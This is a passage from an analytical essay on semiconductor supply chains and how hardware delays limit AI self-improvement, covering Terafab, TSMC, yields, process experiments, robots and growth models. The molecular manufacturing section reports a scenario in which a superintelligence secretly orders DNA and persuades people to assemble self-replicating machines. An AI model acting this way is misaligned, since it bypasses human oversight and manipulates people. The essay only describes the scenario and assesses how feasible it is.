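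By October, Terafab was also talking to TSMC. It had offered TSMC funding, part ownership and guaranteed purchases in return for new capacity, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), which summarizes a report by Culpium. TSMC confirmed the talks on October 15. Wei's one firm condition was that TSMC run the fab, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026). On those terms, TSMC could keep its recipes secret and decide how to operate the machines. SpaceX would be paying for a foundry's capacity, much as Nvidia does, but at a fab on its own site.

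### The 2028 target and the terawatt goal

In October Musk said Terafab aimed to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

Jin (2026) reported in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* that builders had poured some of the concrete foundations by late September. TSMC's second Arizona fab will take at least 14 months to go from finished building to volume production. If Terafab takes 14 months, its building has to be ready by July 2027, about ten months after those foundations were poured. TSMC plans to go from announcement to production in 15 to 20 months at one of its sites in Taiwan, so the date is conceivable for an experienced company. For a new operator using an unfinished process,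 2029 or 2030 seems more likely.

Terafab also has to buy the same machines as other chipmakers. It has begun ordering from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Musk said ASML and other suppliers had expedited their shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. But by July, chipmakers had ordered nearly all of ASML's planned EUV output for 2027. Unless ASML builds more machines than it planned, sending some to Terafab early will delay deliveries to other chipmakers.

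Terafab's long-term goal is a terawatt of computing hardware a year, or 1,000 gigawatts. At Patel's 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, it would need 3,500 machines, about five times as many as the world may have by the end of 2030. ASML would need 32 years to build them at 110 a year. Even chips that used no high-bandwidth memory would take about 2,000 machines. Terafab can't reach its goal by owning fabs unless EUV machine production also grows enormously or another technology replaces EUV.

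The first phase is far smaller, at $16.8 billion. That is about a quarter of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026, but more than four-fifths of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, puts that spending at $20.7 billion. The company could still withdraw cheaply, since capefearadvisors calculates in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that leaving a local tax agreement would currently cost it only $10 million. The same analysis puts the cost of the full project at $119 billion.

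According to TechRadar, SpaceX is building a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in the meantime, and it expects to keep buying most of its hardware from other companies even if Terafab succeeds.

### Intel's lost lead

Intel shows what can go wrong when a company makes its own chips. For decades its designers and process engineers worked closely together, and its fabs were usually ahead of competitors'. Intel then tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area with its 10-nanometer process. EUV lithography wasn't ready, so Intel had to print the finest layers with repeated exposures on older machines, and yields were poor. Intel had expected to ship 10-nanometer processors around 2016, but volume shipments began in 2019. TSMC had started volume production of its comparable 7-nanometer process in 2018.

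The delay in the fabs also held up Intel's designs. Intel had designed its new processor cores for the 10-nanometer process, so it kept selling updated versions of a 2015 design made on the older process. Its rival AMD had given up its factories in 2009. When AMD's usual foundry, GlobalFoundries, abandoned its 7-nanometer process in 2018, AMD used TSMC instead and released 7-nanometer processors the next year.

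Suppose each manufacturing project has an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. A company that depends on its own processor fab, memory fab and packaging plant has a 51% chance that all three will be ready (0.8³). A company that prepares its processor for two foundries has a 96% chance that at least one will be ready (1 − 0.2²). The second company still needs memory and packaging, and it pays for extra design work, though AI is making that work cheaper.

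Intel's failure came from one overambitious manufacturing process, a mistake a foundry can also make. Integration made the failure more damaging because Intel could not quickly move its designs to another manufacturer.

Intel has since concluded that even its own large processor business can't support its fabs alone. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company would leave chip manufacturing if it couldn't find an outside customer, according to Reuters' *Tesla Becomes 1st Major Customer for Intel's 14A Chipmaking Process* (2026). A new process costs so much that its owner has to spread the cost over a huge number of wafers. An AI developer that built a fab for its own chips would have to do the same with fewer products than Intel has.

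### China's domestic chain

China is trying to integrate its chip supply chain on a national scale, partly because US export controls have left it little choice. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them, and other Chinese companies are developing memory and chipmaking machines, including an EUV machine that is still years from production. The government can push these companies to cooperate and can direct chips to the projects it favors. In 2024 Patel argued that China could concentrate its computing power quickly if it chose to, because it builds power plants and substations much faster than the United States.

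Advanced chips are the harder problem. Patel also estimated China's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at zero or a very small percentage. At the time, China was making fewer than a million AI chips a year and still getting more than a million from Nvidia. Its output may have grown since.

The gap partly reflects the export controls, because a company in Texas could buy EUV machines that SMIC can't. But it also shows how hard it is to replace foreign suppliers, even for a large country with money and skilled engineers. China hadn't replaced all of them. Patel said in 2024 that China had recently accounted for about 48% of ASML's revenue, by buying older types of machine.

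### Building a fab or paying for one

An AI developer that wants more chips can build a fab or pay an existing chipmaker to expand. Nvidia has chosen to pay, and its inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments came to $145 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than eight times the cost of Terafab's first phase.

Chipmakers have used the same approach with their own suppliers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought about 23% of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research, largely to speed up EUV. ASML later lent Zeiss money and prepaid for optics. But ASML bought Cymer outright in 2013, when weak light sources were holding back EUV machines. Ownership made sense there because ASML was Cymer's main customer for EUV sources and already understood the technology.

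Suppose two AI developers each pay for a production line that can process 25,000 wafers a month. One pays TSMC, which starts volume production in mid-2028 with a yield of 80%. The other builds its own fab, which starts a year later and has a yield of 40% in its first year. By mid-2030, the first developer has received the equivalent of 480,000 defect-free wafers, and the second 120,000. The second might catch up later, but a developer that expects AI to advance quickly would care most about those first two years.

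The main weakness of prepayment is that the foundry can still refuse a large order because it doubts the forecast, or give priority to another customer. Musk's case for Terafab rests on this problem, which would be a good reason to build if no foundry would expand at any price. But TSMC's willingness to discuss running a fab in Texas suggests that a customer with enough money can still persuade it to expand.

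Sharing data could provide some of the other benefits of ownership. A developer could give the foundry early versions of its designs and evidence of its future demand. It could also run its AI on the foundry's computers to study defects and machine settings, so that the recipes stay at the foundry. The foundry would have to trust that the AI wouldn't pass its secrets to a rival, and TSMC might reasonably refuse.

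For chips needed before about 2030, paying an experienced foundry and sharing data with it therefore looks better than owning a volume fab. A small research fab like Tesla's is easier to justify because it costs far less, can keep its queues short, and lets engineers try ideas that a busy foundry wouldn't risk on its production lines. But what they learn may not work at TSMC, where the machines and recipes are different, so the developer would still need a foundry willing to test the results.

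## What a far more capable AI could speed up, and what it could not

Even if an AI could do the work of the best expert in every chip industry job, and its owner could run a million copies, getting from a finished design to a working data center would still take much of the time it takes now. People spend only part of that time thinking. How much time the AI could save depends on what causes each delay.

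| Cause of delay | Example | What unlimited expert thinking could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical process time | Depositing and etching layers, aging chips for 1,000 hours | Fewer or shorter steps, once someone has developed a new process | TSMC's N3E is faster to make than N3B because it needs fewer exposures |
| Queueing | Wafers waiting for a machine | The order in which lots go through | A gain of about 6% over a simple rule, in simulation |
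| Experiments | Finding the settings for a new etching step | Fewer and better-chosen trials | Cost cut by half, in simulation |
| Construction and tool building | Fabs, EUV machines, mirrors | Better plans and faster fault-finding, then robots | TSMC validates new machines over 20% faster |
| Human decisions | Contracts, permits, approval of a new recipe | Better forecasts and evidence, though people still have to agree | ASML raised its plans within months when demand became clear |

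A wafer probably spends only a small part of its time in the fab being processed, and most of the rest waiting. Rapidus promises to finish priority lots in 15 days, compared with the usual 120 for all lots. If it succeeds, the processing steps take no more than about an eighth of the normal cycle time.

### More chips from the machines already installed

The quickest gains need no new equipment. If a fab makes 100,000 dies a month and 60% of them work, raising the yield to 80% gives 80,000 good dies instead of 60,000, a third more from the same wafers and machines. If TSMC did this with 180,000 wafers a month, the gain would equal 60,000 extra wafers a month, more than two new fab phases would add.

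If defects land at random, a fab has to eliminate 56% of them to raise its yield from 60% to 80%. Going from 80% to 100% would add only 25% more working chips. TSMC doesn't publish its yields, but it has made 3-nanometer chips since 2022, so it has probably made many of the easy improvements already. A new process, or a new company's first fab, has more room to improve.

Chipmakers already use AI for this work but publish few results. Samsung (2026) described AI agents that trace the causes of faults, and a virtual copy of its Pyeongtaek fab for testing changes. The only time saving it reported was for circuit design. TSMC's *Intelligent operations* reports that the company uses AI to learn new processes faster. Nvidia (2026) reports that TSMC also has image-recognition software that finds defects a few nanometers across. Neither Samsung nor TSMC gives a figure for yield. Both have good reason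 to keep such figures secret, so the lack of figures doesn't mean the gains are small.

AI could also raise chip output by reducing the time machines are out of order. ASML (2026) says that in early pilots, AI found certain faults in its machines more than 70% faster than before, and as accurately as engineers did. Patel assumes that an EUV machine runs 90% of the time, so eliminating all downtime would let it print at most 11% more wafers. If engineers spend half of the downtime looking for faults, and AI cuts that time by 70%, the machine runs 93.5% of the time and prints about 4% more wafers. Across 275 machines, that is equivalent to adding 11 machines, about a sixth of the number ASML expected to ship in 2026. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because the pilots covered only some faults and engineers still have to replace the broken parts.

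ASML also upgraded many older machines at customers' fabs in 2025, according to Dassen's *Message from our CFO*. AI now helps tune the EUV light source. ASML says early tests at one customer increased the light power reaching the wafer, but it doesn't say by how much.

The gain from better scheduling is harder to evaluate because it depends on how the fab scheduled work before. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to choose which lot each machine should process next. They tested it in a detailed simulation based on real industrial data, using ten situations that were not part of its training. The best version of the AI raised throughput by 20.7% compared with processing lots in order of arrival.

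However, a simple rule that always picked the lot with the shortest processing time raised throughput by 13.9%. The AI was only about 6% better than the rule, and the margins of error overlap. TSMC already schedules its fabs with optimization software, so it may have less to gain. Nvidia reports "notable improvements in fab productivity" from running TSMC's scheduling calculations on its GPUs, but gives no figure. If a fab's scarcest machines are already busy 95% of the time, better scheduling can't get more than about 5% extra out of them.

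If a fab raised its yield from 60% to 80%, its machines' running time by 4% and its scheduling efficiency by 5%, it would make about 45% more good dies. It could do this without new construction, but it couldn't repeat the gain every year. The extra dies would also need memory, which is even scarcer.

### Faster mask computation

Nvidia says its software improves the "cost effectiveness or cycle time" of the calculation that corrects a mask's shapes at TSMC by 20% to 50% over ordinary processors, for the same total cost. Samsung claims a 20-fold gain in performance from the same software. The two figures probably measure different things, since a calculation can run 20 times as fast on hardware that also costs far more. Either way, the effect on the schedule is modest. If the calculation took ten days, making it instant would cut ten days from the roughly one year between tape-out and volume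 shipment.

AI could save more time by writing the rules for these corrections, which engineers have to develop for every layer of a new process. The rules can run to tens of thousands of lines, because each trouble spot may need its own fix, and one fix can interfere with another. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) used a language model to write them. The model changed the rules, ran a commercial simulator, checked where the printed edges would be wrong, and recorded what it had learned before trying again.

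After ten trials on each of ten small areas of a transistor layer, the average worst error fell from 18.3 nanometers to 5.4. On a wiring layer, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. A standard statistical method hardly improved either layer because it could only tune settings chosen in advance, while the language model could write a new rule for a particular shape. The language model was fairly small, so stronger models might do better. But the layouts came from an academic 45-nanometer kit, and the researchers didn't print any wafers. A real 2-nanometer process would be harder to simulate accurately.

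### Making AI chips in older fabs

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, suggested in an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that AI companies could use older fabs if the newest ones are full. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion calculations a second in a 16-bit number format. The newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion in the same format, only about three times as many, and part of that gain comes from better design. Dwarkesh Patel therefore guessed that modern chips made at 7 nanometers might do half as much work per wafer as those from a leading fab, and that old fabs could add 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing capacity.

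Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to a chip's performance. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and the Chinese company DeepSeek ran one of its models on 160 GPUs at a time. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to cross the slow connections. Nvidia's Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the previous generation, Hopper, when two Chinese models produce 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, even though its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

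The 20-fold gap is good evidence that connections between chips matter, but weak evidence against using old fabs, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. Better design and networking must explain most of the difference, and an AI could apply some of those improvements to a 7-nanometer chip. Patel accepts this, but says that some of what Nvidia does at 3 nanometers is impossible at 7. Patel also thinks companies might use old fabs anyway if they needed computing power desperately enough.

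Making AI chips on 7-nanometer wafers would add less computing capacity than Dwarkesh Patel suggested. He assumed about 150,000 of these wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, so the 7-nanometer wafers would supply the equivalent of 33 gigawatts if each did as much work as a 3-nanometer wafer. They would supply 16 gigawatts if each did half as much, and less than two if each did a twentieth. Other products already use much of this capacity, and AI chips made at 7 nanometers would still need packaging and fast memory.

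Dwarkesh Patel also asked whether AI chips could use ordinary memory instead of HBM, to get more out of each memory wafer. Dylan Patel replied that ordinary memory delivers at most about a twentieth as much data per second as HBM4 along the same length of chip edge. AI run on such chips would be cheap but slow. It might suit work that can wait overnight, but Dylan Patel doubts many customers want it. Fast answers would matter even more for an AI's research on improving itself.

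### Why process research needs real wafers

A new process node could improve AI chips more than an old fab could, but developing one takes many experiments. Plasma etching, for example, uses an electrically charged gas to cut into the wafer. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) explain that engineers can't calculate the right settings for a step like this because the result depends on countless interactions between the gas, the wafer and the walls of the machine. One trial costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test about a hundred of the many trillions of possible combinations of settings.

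Researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research created a game in which players had to find settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape in a simulated wafer. Testing each set of settings cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Three statistical algorithms working alone made 300 attempts, and only 13 beat the engineer. When the engineer made the early choices and the best algorithm took over at the right moment, the typical cost fell to $52,000.

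The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress, so knowledge reduces the number of trials needed. A modern AI that has read the scientific literature would start with far more knowledge than those algorithms and might not need the engineer. How much further the cost could fall is unknown, because no player in the game had both an expert's knowledge and an algorithm's precision.

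Lower cost doesn't necessarily mean less time. The engineers tested about four sets of settings per batch, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches in a row. The algorithms tested one set at a time, so $52,000 would pay for between 10 and 26 batches, depending on how the engineers and algorithms divided the choices. An AI trying to save time should therefore run more trials at once, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

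Simulation could replace some of the trials. Nvidia says TSMC now runs chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times as fast on average, which lets it rule out more candidates before using a wafer. Predicting what a particular machine will do is harder. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on simulating etching, cites a neural network that predicted one kind of etching error to within 15% on average. It also says most such models cover only a few key measurements. Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will still need new data near the target, where small interactions between settings matter most.

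Experiments on real films support this. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), an algorithm found good settings for growing a thin film, and the researchers turned its results into a strategy that a person could follow. The person almost matched the algorithm's best film, but needed 58 runs. The experiment had only four settings to adjust, while a complete chip process has thousands.

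If simulation could replace 80 of every 100 trials, development would need a fifth as many wafers. No published result shows that this is possible for a leading-edge process. A far more capable AI might replace more trials by building more accurate simulators, but it would still need measurements from real machines to calibrate them.

### How many experiments fit into a year

Engineers can test a single step in days, but some problems appear only when a wafer is nearly finished. An electrical fault might depend on how the 10th layer interacts with the 60th. Each attempt to fix it takes as long as running a wafer through the fab.

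| Type of experiment | Time per round | Rounds in a row in one year | Rounds in a row in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on a test wafer (a guess) | 2 days | 182 | 912 |
| Priority lot, as Rapidus promises | 15 days | 24 | 121 |
| Ordinary lot, as Rapidus promises | 50 days | 7 | 36 |
| Ordinary lot at a typical fab | 120 days | 3 | 15 |

Suppose a problem takes 12 rounds of fabrication to solve, at 120 days each, or almost four years in total. Engineers may also spend a week studying the results of each round. An AI that did that analysis instantly would save 12 weeks. An AI that learned twice as much from each round would need only six rounds and would save two years. If the fab also cut the time per round to 50 days, the work would take ten months. Choosing better experiments and moving wafers faster therefore help much more than thinking faster between experiments.

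Fabs can run many experiments at once. Engineers can treat each wafer in a lot differently, start new lots before earlier ones finish, or stop a few wafers partway for inspection. An AI could plan far more of these tests than people can and prepare a response to every likely result. But it couldn't apply an unexpected result to wafers already started. TSMC needs five to seven years for a new node, which leaves time for at most 15 to 21 full-length experiments in a row, so a few well-chosen shortcuts could speed up development considerably.

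### Robots that build factories and more robots

Building fabs and assembling machines takes physical work, so Forethought's chip production loop includes robots that build fabs and more robots. If twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots in the same time, production grows exponentially. If the robots also improve their own technology, the growth rate rises. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that this loop could keep accelerating by itself.

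*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output in growth. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. By this estimate, production could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The first doubling would take several years, because robots and the machine tools to make them would be scarce. Electricity output would take about four years to double.

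Tables like these show that ordinary industry could grow very fast, but they are less informative about advanced chips. Their 402 categories cover a whole economy, which is too coarse to isolate an EUV mirror that only one company makes. Suppose the output of EUV machines grew by 30% a year while everything else in the chip supply chain doubled every year. After five years, the rest of the chain could support 32 times as many chips, but there would be enough EUV machines for less than four times as many.

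Building those machines takes skills that few people have. Patel says each EUV machine needs about 18 mirrors and guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the mirrors. Much of what they know isn't written down. Wang argues in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* that such knowledge should circulate among the companies in a supply chain, and that successful industries tend to grow in clusters where this happens.

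Binder argues that when machines lack some of the necessary skills, automation still frees workers for whatever tasks remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but it's less convincing for polishing mirrors, where a newly retrained worker can't replace a specialist with years of practice.

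Once one robot has learned to polish a mirror, its owner can copy the skill to all the others, which is a large advantage over human experts, who have to train each apprentice. AI can also help before robots are good enough to do the work. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect a first phase in which AI directs human workers. It might guide a less experienced technician through each step and record what the specialists do. Recording specialists requires their cooperation, and some skills depend on touch or sound that a camera doesn't capture.

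Humanoid robots would probably add little inside a working fab, where automatic vehicles already carry the wafers and machines process them. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoid robots aren't suited to advanced manufacturing. Robots would help more with construction, machine assembly and repairs. But robots making robots isn't enough by itself to set off runaway growth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a Japanese plant that opened in 1981, where industrial robots built other robots with only about 100 people supervising. The automation succeeded, but it didn't have that effect, partly because robots could not yet do most of the other work in the economy.

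Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Today's fabs take about 17 weeks to finish a wafer, and in that time the economy would double 17 times, becoming about 131,000 times as large. The fabs would produce far too few chips for the robots that needed them. Weekly doubling would therefore require a much faster way of making chips, or robots that needed hardly any.

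Development time is another limit. ASML first demonstrated its 1,000-watt EUV light source in April 2025, according to *Our business strategy*, about five years before the faster machines are due. An AI could shorten that time by finding faults sooner and planning tests better, but the parts would still have to run for a long time before anyone knew whether they would last.

### Decisions that people still have to make

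A chipmaker may be slow to use even good advice from an AI, because fabs test changes carefully to avoid spoiling wafers. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, warns that contamination or low yield in a fab can spread through several later steps before anyone notices. In a fab phase that starts 25,000 wafers a month, a bad setting that went undetected for three months could spoil 75,000 wafers.

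Engineers also like to know why a recipe works. In the Lam Research game, people changed one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many at once and gave no explanation. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find such recipes hard to accept. A language model can explain its choices, although its explanation could be wrong. A long record of good results would probably persuade a fab to approve changes faster, but that record would also take time to build.

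However capable an AI is, it would also need other people to agree to contracts and investment. But in an emergency, governments could quickly shorten the resulting delays by speeding up permits or ordering companies to share capacity, without any advance in technology.

### Molecular manufacturing

Some people think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, wouldn't need fabs at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than 20 years, describes a scenario in which one works out which proteins would assemble themselves into tiny machines. It emails commercial laboratories to order the matching DNA, then persuades someone to mix what they send back. The first machines build better ones, which eventually build almost anything atom by atom, including computers.

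This idea, called molecular manufacturing, was developed by the engineer Eric Drexler in the 1980s. Its appeal comes from self-copying. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a tool that placed one atom per second would take more than a quadrillion years to build a one-gram object. But if a machine made of a billion atoms could place a million atoms per second, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After 46 doublings, in about 13 hours, the machines would weigh more than a gram. With enough material and energy, they could outweigh a factory a few days later.

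Living cells are the best evidence that something like this is possible. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, using molecular machines that build proteins from instructions in DNA. Experiments with molecules can also be faster than experiments with chips. If ordering DNA and testing the result takes two weeks, a laboratory can run 26 rounds a year, compared with three rounds of full-length wafer experiments.

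But cells build soft structures in water, and a computer to rival a modern chip would need billions of hard, precise parts, all connected correctly. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the "fingers" of a molecular machine would be too big to handle single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that the machines wouldn't need such fingers, since enzymes already assemble molecules without them. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the idea and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast such machines would work or how many errors they would make.

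Even sympathetic writers expect slow progress at first. Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compares the first molecular factory to ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. Very few people would be able to do anything useful with it, and decades of development would follow. The article also says that AI might greatly speed up physical development, so this timeline may not apply to a superintelligence.

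A commenter on *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. The commenter imagines engineered creatures that multiply like flies, turn into larger biological robots and then build ordinary factories. Such creatures could provide labor quickly if anyone could design them, but the factories would still need EUV machines or a replacement for them to make advanced chips.

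Researchers have moved single atoms with special microscopes since 1989, and AI can now design new proteins that work. But nobody has publicly shown a molecular machine that can build a wide range of products, or one designed from scratch that can copy itself. Davidson and MacAskill place this kind of manufacturing in the last of their three phases, after robots that build more robots.

The main uncertainty is how much a superintelligence could work out without experiments. If it needed ten two-week rounds of experiments, it could have its first machines in about five months, sooner than a new chip gets from tape-out to volume shipment. If it needed 200 rounds, it would take almost eight years, longer than TSMC takes to develop a node. Nobody knows which number is closer, but process engineers still need real wafers after decades of simulation, which is a reason to expect the higher one.

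## How hardware delays limit the speed of AI self-improvement

The wait for each new chip limits how often an AI can benefit from its own hardware designs. The effect on AI progress also depends on how much each generation improves on the last and how far better software can substitute for better chips.

### From months to growth rates

If each chip generation multiplies performance by *m* and takes *τ* years, performance grows every year by a factor of:

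*m*^(1/*τ*)

If each generation is 2.5 times as fast as the one before, then on the 30-month schedule worked out earlier (*τ* = 2.5 years), performance multiplies by 1.44 each year. Instant design would shorten the schedule to 12 months, and performance would multiply by 2.5 each year.

| Schedule for one generation | Months | Growth per year | Months to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 1.44-fold | 23 |
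| Design ten times as fast | 13.8 | 2.2-fold | 10 |
| Instant design | 12 | 2.5-fold | 9 |
| Instant design, no respin | 8 | 4.0-fold | 6 |
| Instant design, no respin, 50-day fabrication | 5.6 | 7.1-fold | 4 |

The faster rows are optimistic because they assume that each generation brings the same improvement no matter how short it is. Part of that improvement usually comes from a new process node, which takes TSMC five to seven years. If better processes and better design each contribute a factor of 1.58, a generation brings a 2.5-fold improvement. If AI speeds up design to one generation a year but processes still improve only every 2.5 years, growth is 1.58 × 1.58^(1/2.5), or 1.9-fold a year.

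Faster design would let companies such as Nvidia start designing each chip later, so that a chip could benefit from an AI trained one year before it ships instead of 2.5 years before. Releases wouldn't necessarily become more frequent, because these companies already release a chip every year by overlapping their projects.

### New chips join a stock of old ones

A new chip also has to be made in large numbers before it matters much. Suppose the chips already installed provide one unit of computing power, and a year's production equals that stock. If factories keep making the old design, the total doubles to 2. If the new chips are 2.5 times as fast, it becomes 3.5. The better design has therefore raised total computing power by a factor of 1.75, not 2.5. If a year's production is a fraction *p* of the stock, the gain is:

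(1 + *pm*) / (1 + *p*)

Production is now larger than in this example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and old chips stay in use, the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, and each year's production is 1.5 times the stock at the start of that year. If every factory then switched overnight to a design 2.5 times as fast, total computing power would be 1.3 times what it would otherwise have been after three months, 1.9 times after a year and 2.3 times after two. Dilution by older chips therefore delays the benefit of a better chip by about a year when output is growing this fast, and by longer when growth slows.

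The computing power used to train leading language models has grown even faster, at fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers can outpace chip sales for a while by running each training job for longer or giving it a larger share of their chips. But the gap doubles every year, so if the largest training run used 2% of the world's AI computing power today, the largest run would need all of it in less than six years.

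### Forethought's estimates for chip technology

A fixed percentage gain per generation gives steady exponential growth if each generation takes the same time. In a self-improvement loop, the gains could get larger, because better chips can run more AI researchers, who then make bigger improvements to the next chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) judges whether this would happen using *r*, the number of times output doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the last.

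They reach their figure for chip technology in several steps:

- Computation per dollar has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research, so *r* starts at about 5.
- That research includes equipment and experiments as well as thinking. They assume that thinking makes up 60% of it, which lowers *r* to 3.
- Better chips can also train more capable models, which they estimate doubles *r* to 6.
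- The easiest discoveries come first, so they lower *r* to about 4.

They reduce *r* a little further because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but it stays comfortably above 1. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate about a 65% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Forethought estimates that chips could still improve by a factor of about a million. Reaching that limit would take 38 years if chips improved 1.44-fold a year, or 15 years at 2.5-fold.

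The value of *r* doesn't depend on how long a chip takes to make, so a simple model can combine *r* with that time. Suppose computation per dollar equals total past research raised to the power *r*, and each turn of the loop takes one year. In the first year, AI increases total past research by a quarter. After that, each year's AI research is proportional to the computation per dollar reached the year before.

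| Value of *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 12 | 556 | Past the million-fold limit |

A one-year delay doesn't prevent acceleration in this model, because each turn can bring a larger gain even if the turns don't get shorter. But the bottom row is hard to believe, because chips become 46 times better between the second and third years. That would probably take several new process nodes, and a typical fab can run only three full-length wafer experiments one after another in a year.

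### Falling returns and missing experiments

The historical figure for *r* already reflects that improvements get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. It also shows that when growth is steady, the return to research (*r*) equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. An *r* of 5 could therefore mean that research effort grew by 7% a year while computation per dollar grew by 35%.

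The return could fall much faster near a physical limit. Davidson and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how soon. Their estimate also relies on the doubling for more capable models. Without it, *r* would be 3 after the third step, and the same one-third cut for used-up discoveries would lower it to 2. If approaching physical limits then halved it, *r* would be 1. The 65% estimate allows for this possibility, though the adjustments behind it are rough guesses.

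The treatment of experiments seems a bigger problem. Lowering *r* from 5 to 3 amounts to assuming this formula:

research effort = thinking^0.6 × equipment and experiments^0.4

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar formula that gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. Spending shares are a reasonable guide to the effects of small changes. If a laboratory hires 1% more engineers, it might get 0.6% or 0.7% more research done.

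But under the formula, thinking can also replace experiments without limit. With a weight of 0.6, a million times as much thinking produces about 4,000 times as much research, even if the fab runs no extra wafers. For that to happen, engineers would have to do 4,000 years of today's research in one year, with the same few rounds of full-length experiments as now. A formula for very large increases in thinking has to allow for the possibility that a shortage of experiments will limit research, however much thinking is added.

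### Can better software make up for slow hardware?

AI developers can improve software without waiting for a fab. Progress therefore depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements make AI training 3 to 10 times as efficient each year. If efficiency triples each year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold.

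If the supply of chips stopped growing but AI doubled the speed of software progress, software would improve 9-fold a year (3²) instead of 3-fold, more than making up for the missing chips. This assumes that software would keep improving without more computing power, which may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the first stage of training improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If progress with a fixed stock of chips were closer to 1.5-fold a year, doubling its speed would give only 2.25-fold.

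Davidson and colleagues think the software loop is about as likely as not to sustain acceleration alone. They cite an estimate of 1.2 for its *r* (range 0.4 to 3.6), adjusted for limited computing power. When loops work together, they add the values of *r*, and so put the chance of acceleration from software and chip technology combined at about 75%. The sum doesn't account for the software gains possibly arriving within months and the chip gains only after a year or more.

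### Can AI researchers replace computing power?

Software research needs experiments too, but they run on computers instead of wafers. If millions of AI researchers shared a fixed number of chips, they might use them far better than people do, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this standard formula:

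*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is research effort, *K* is the computing power available for research, *L* is research labor by people or AI, and *γ* is the weight given to computing power. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*), which has the same form as the chip formula above.

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative. For example, if *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1. With equal weights the formula becomes:

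*F* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

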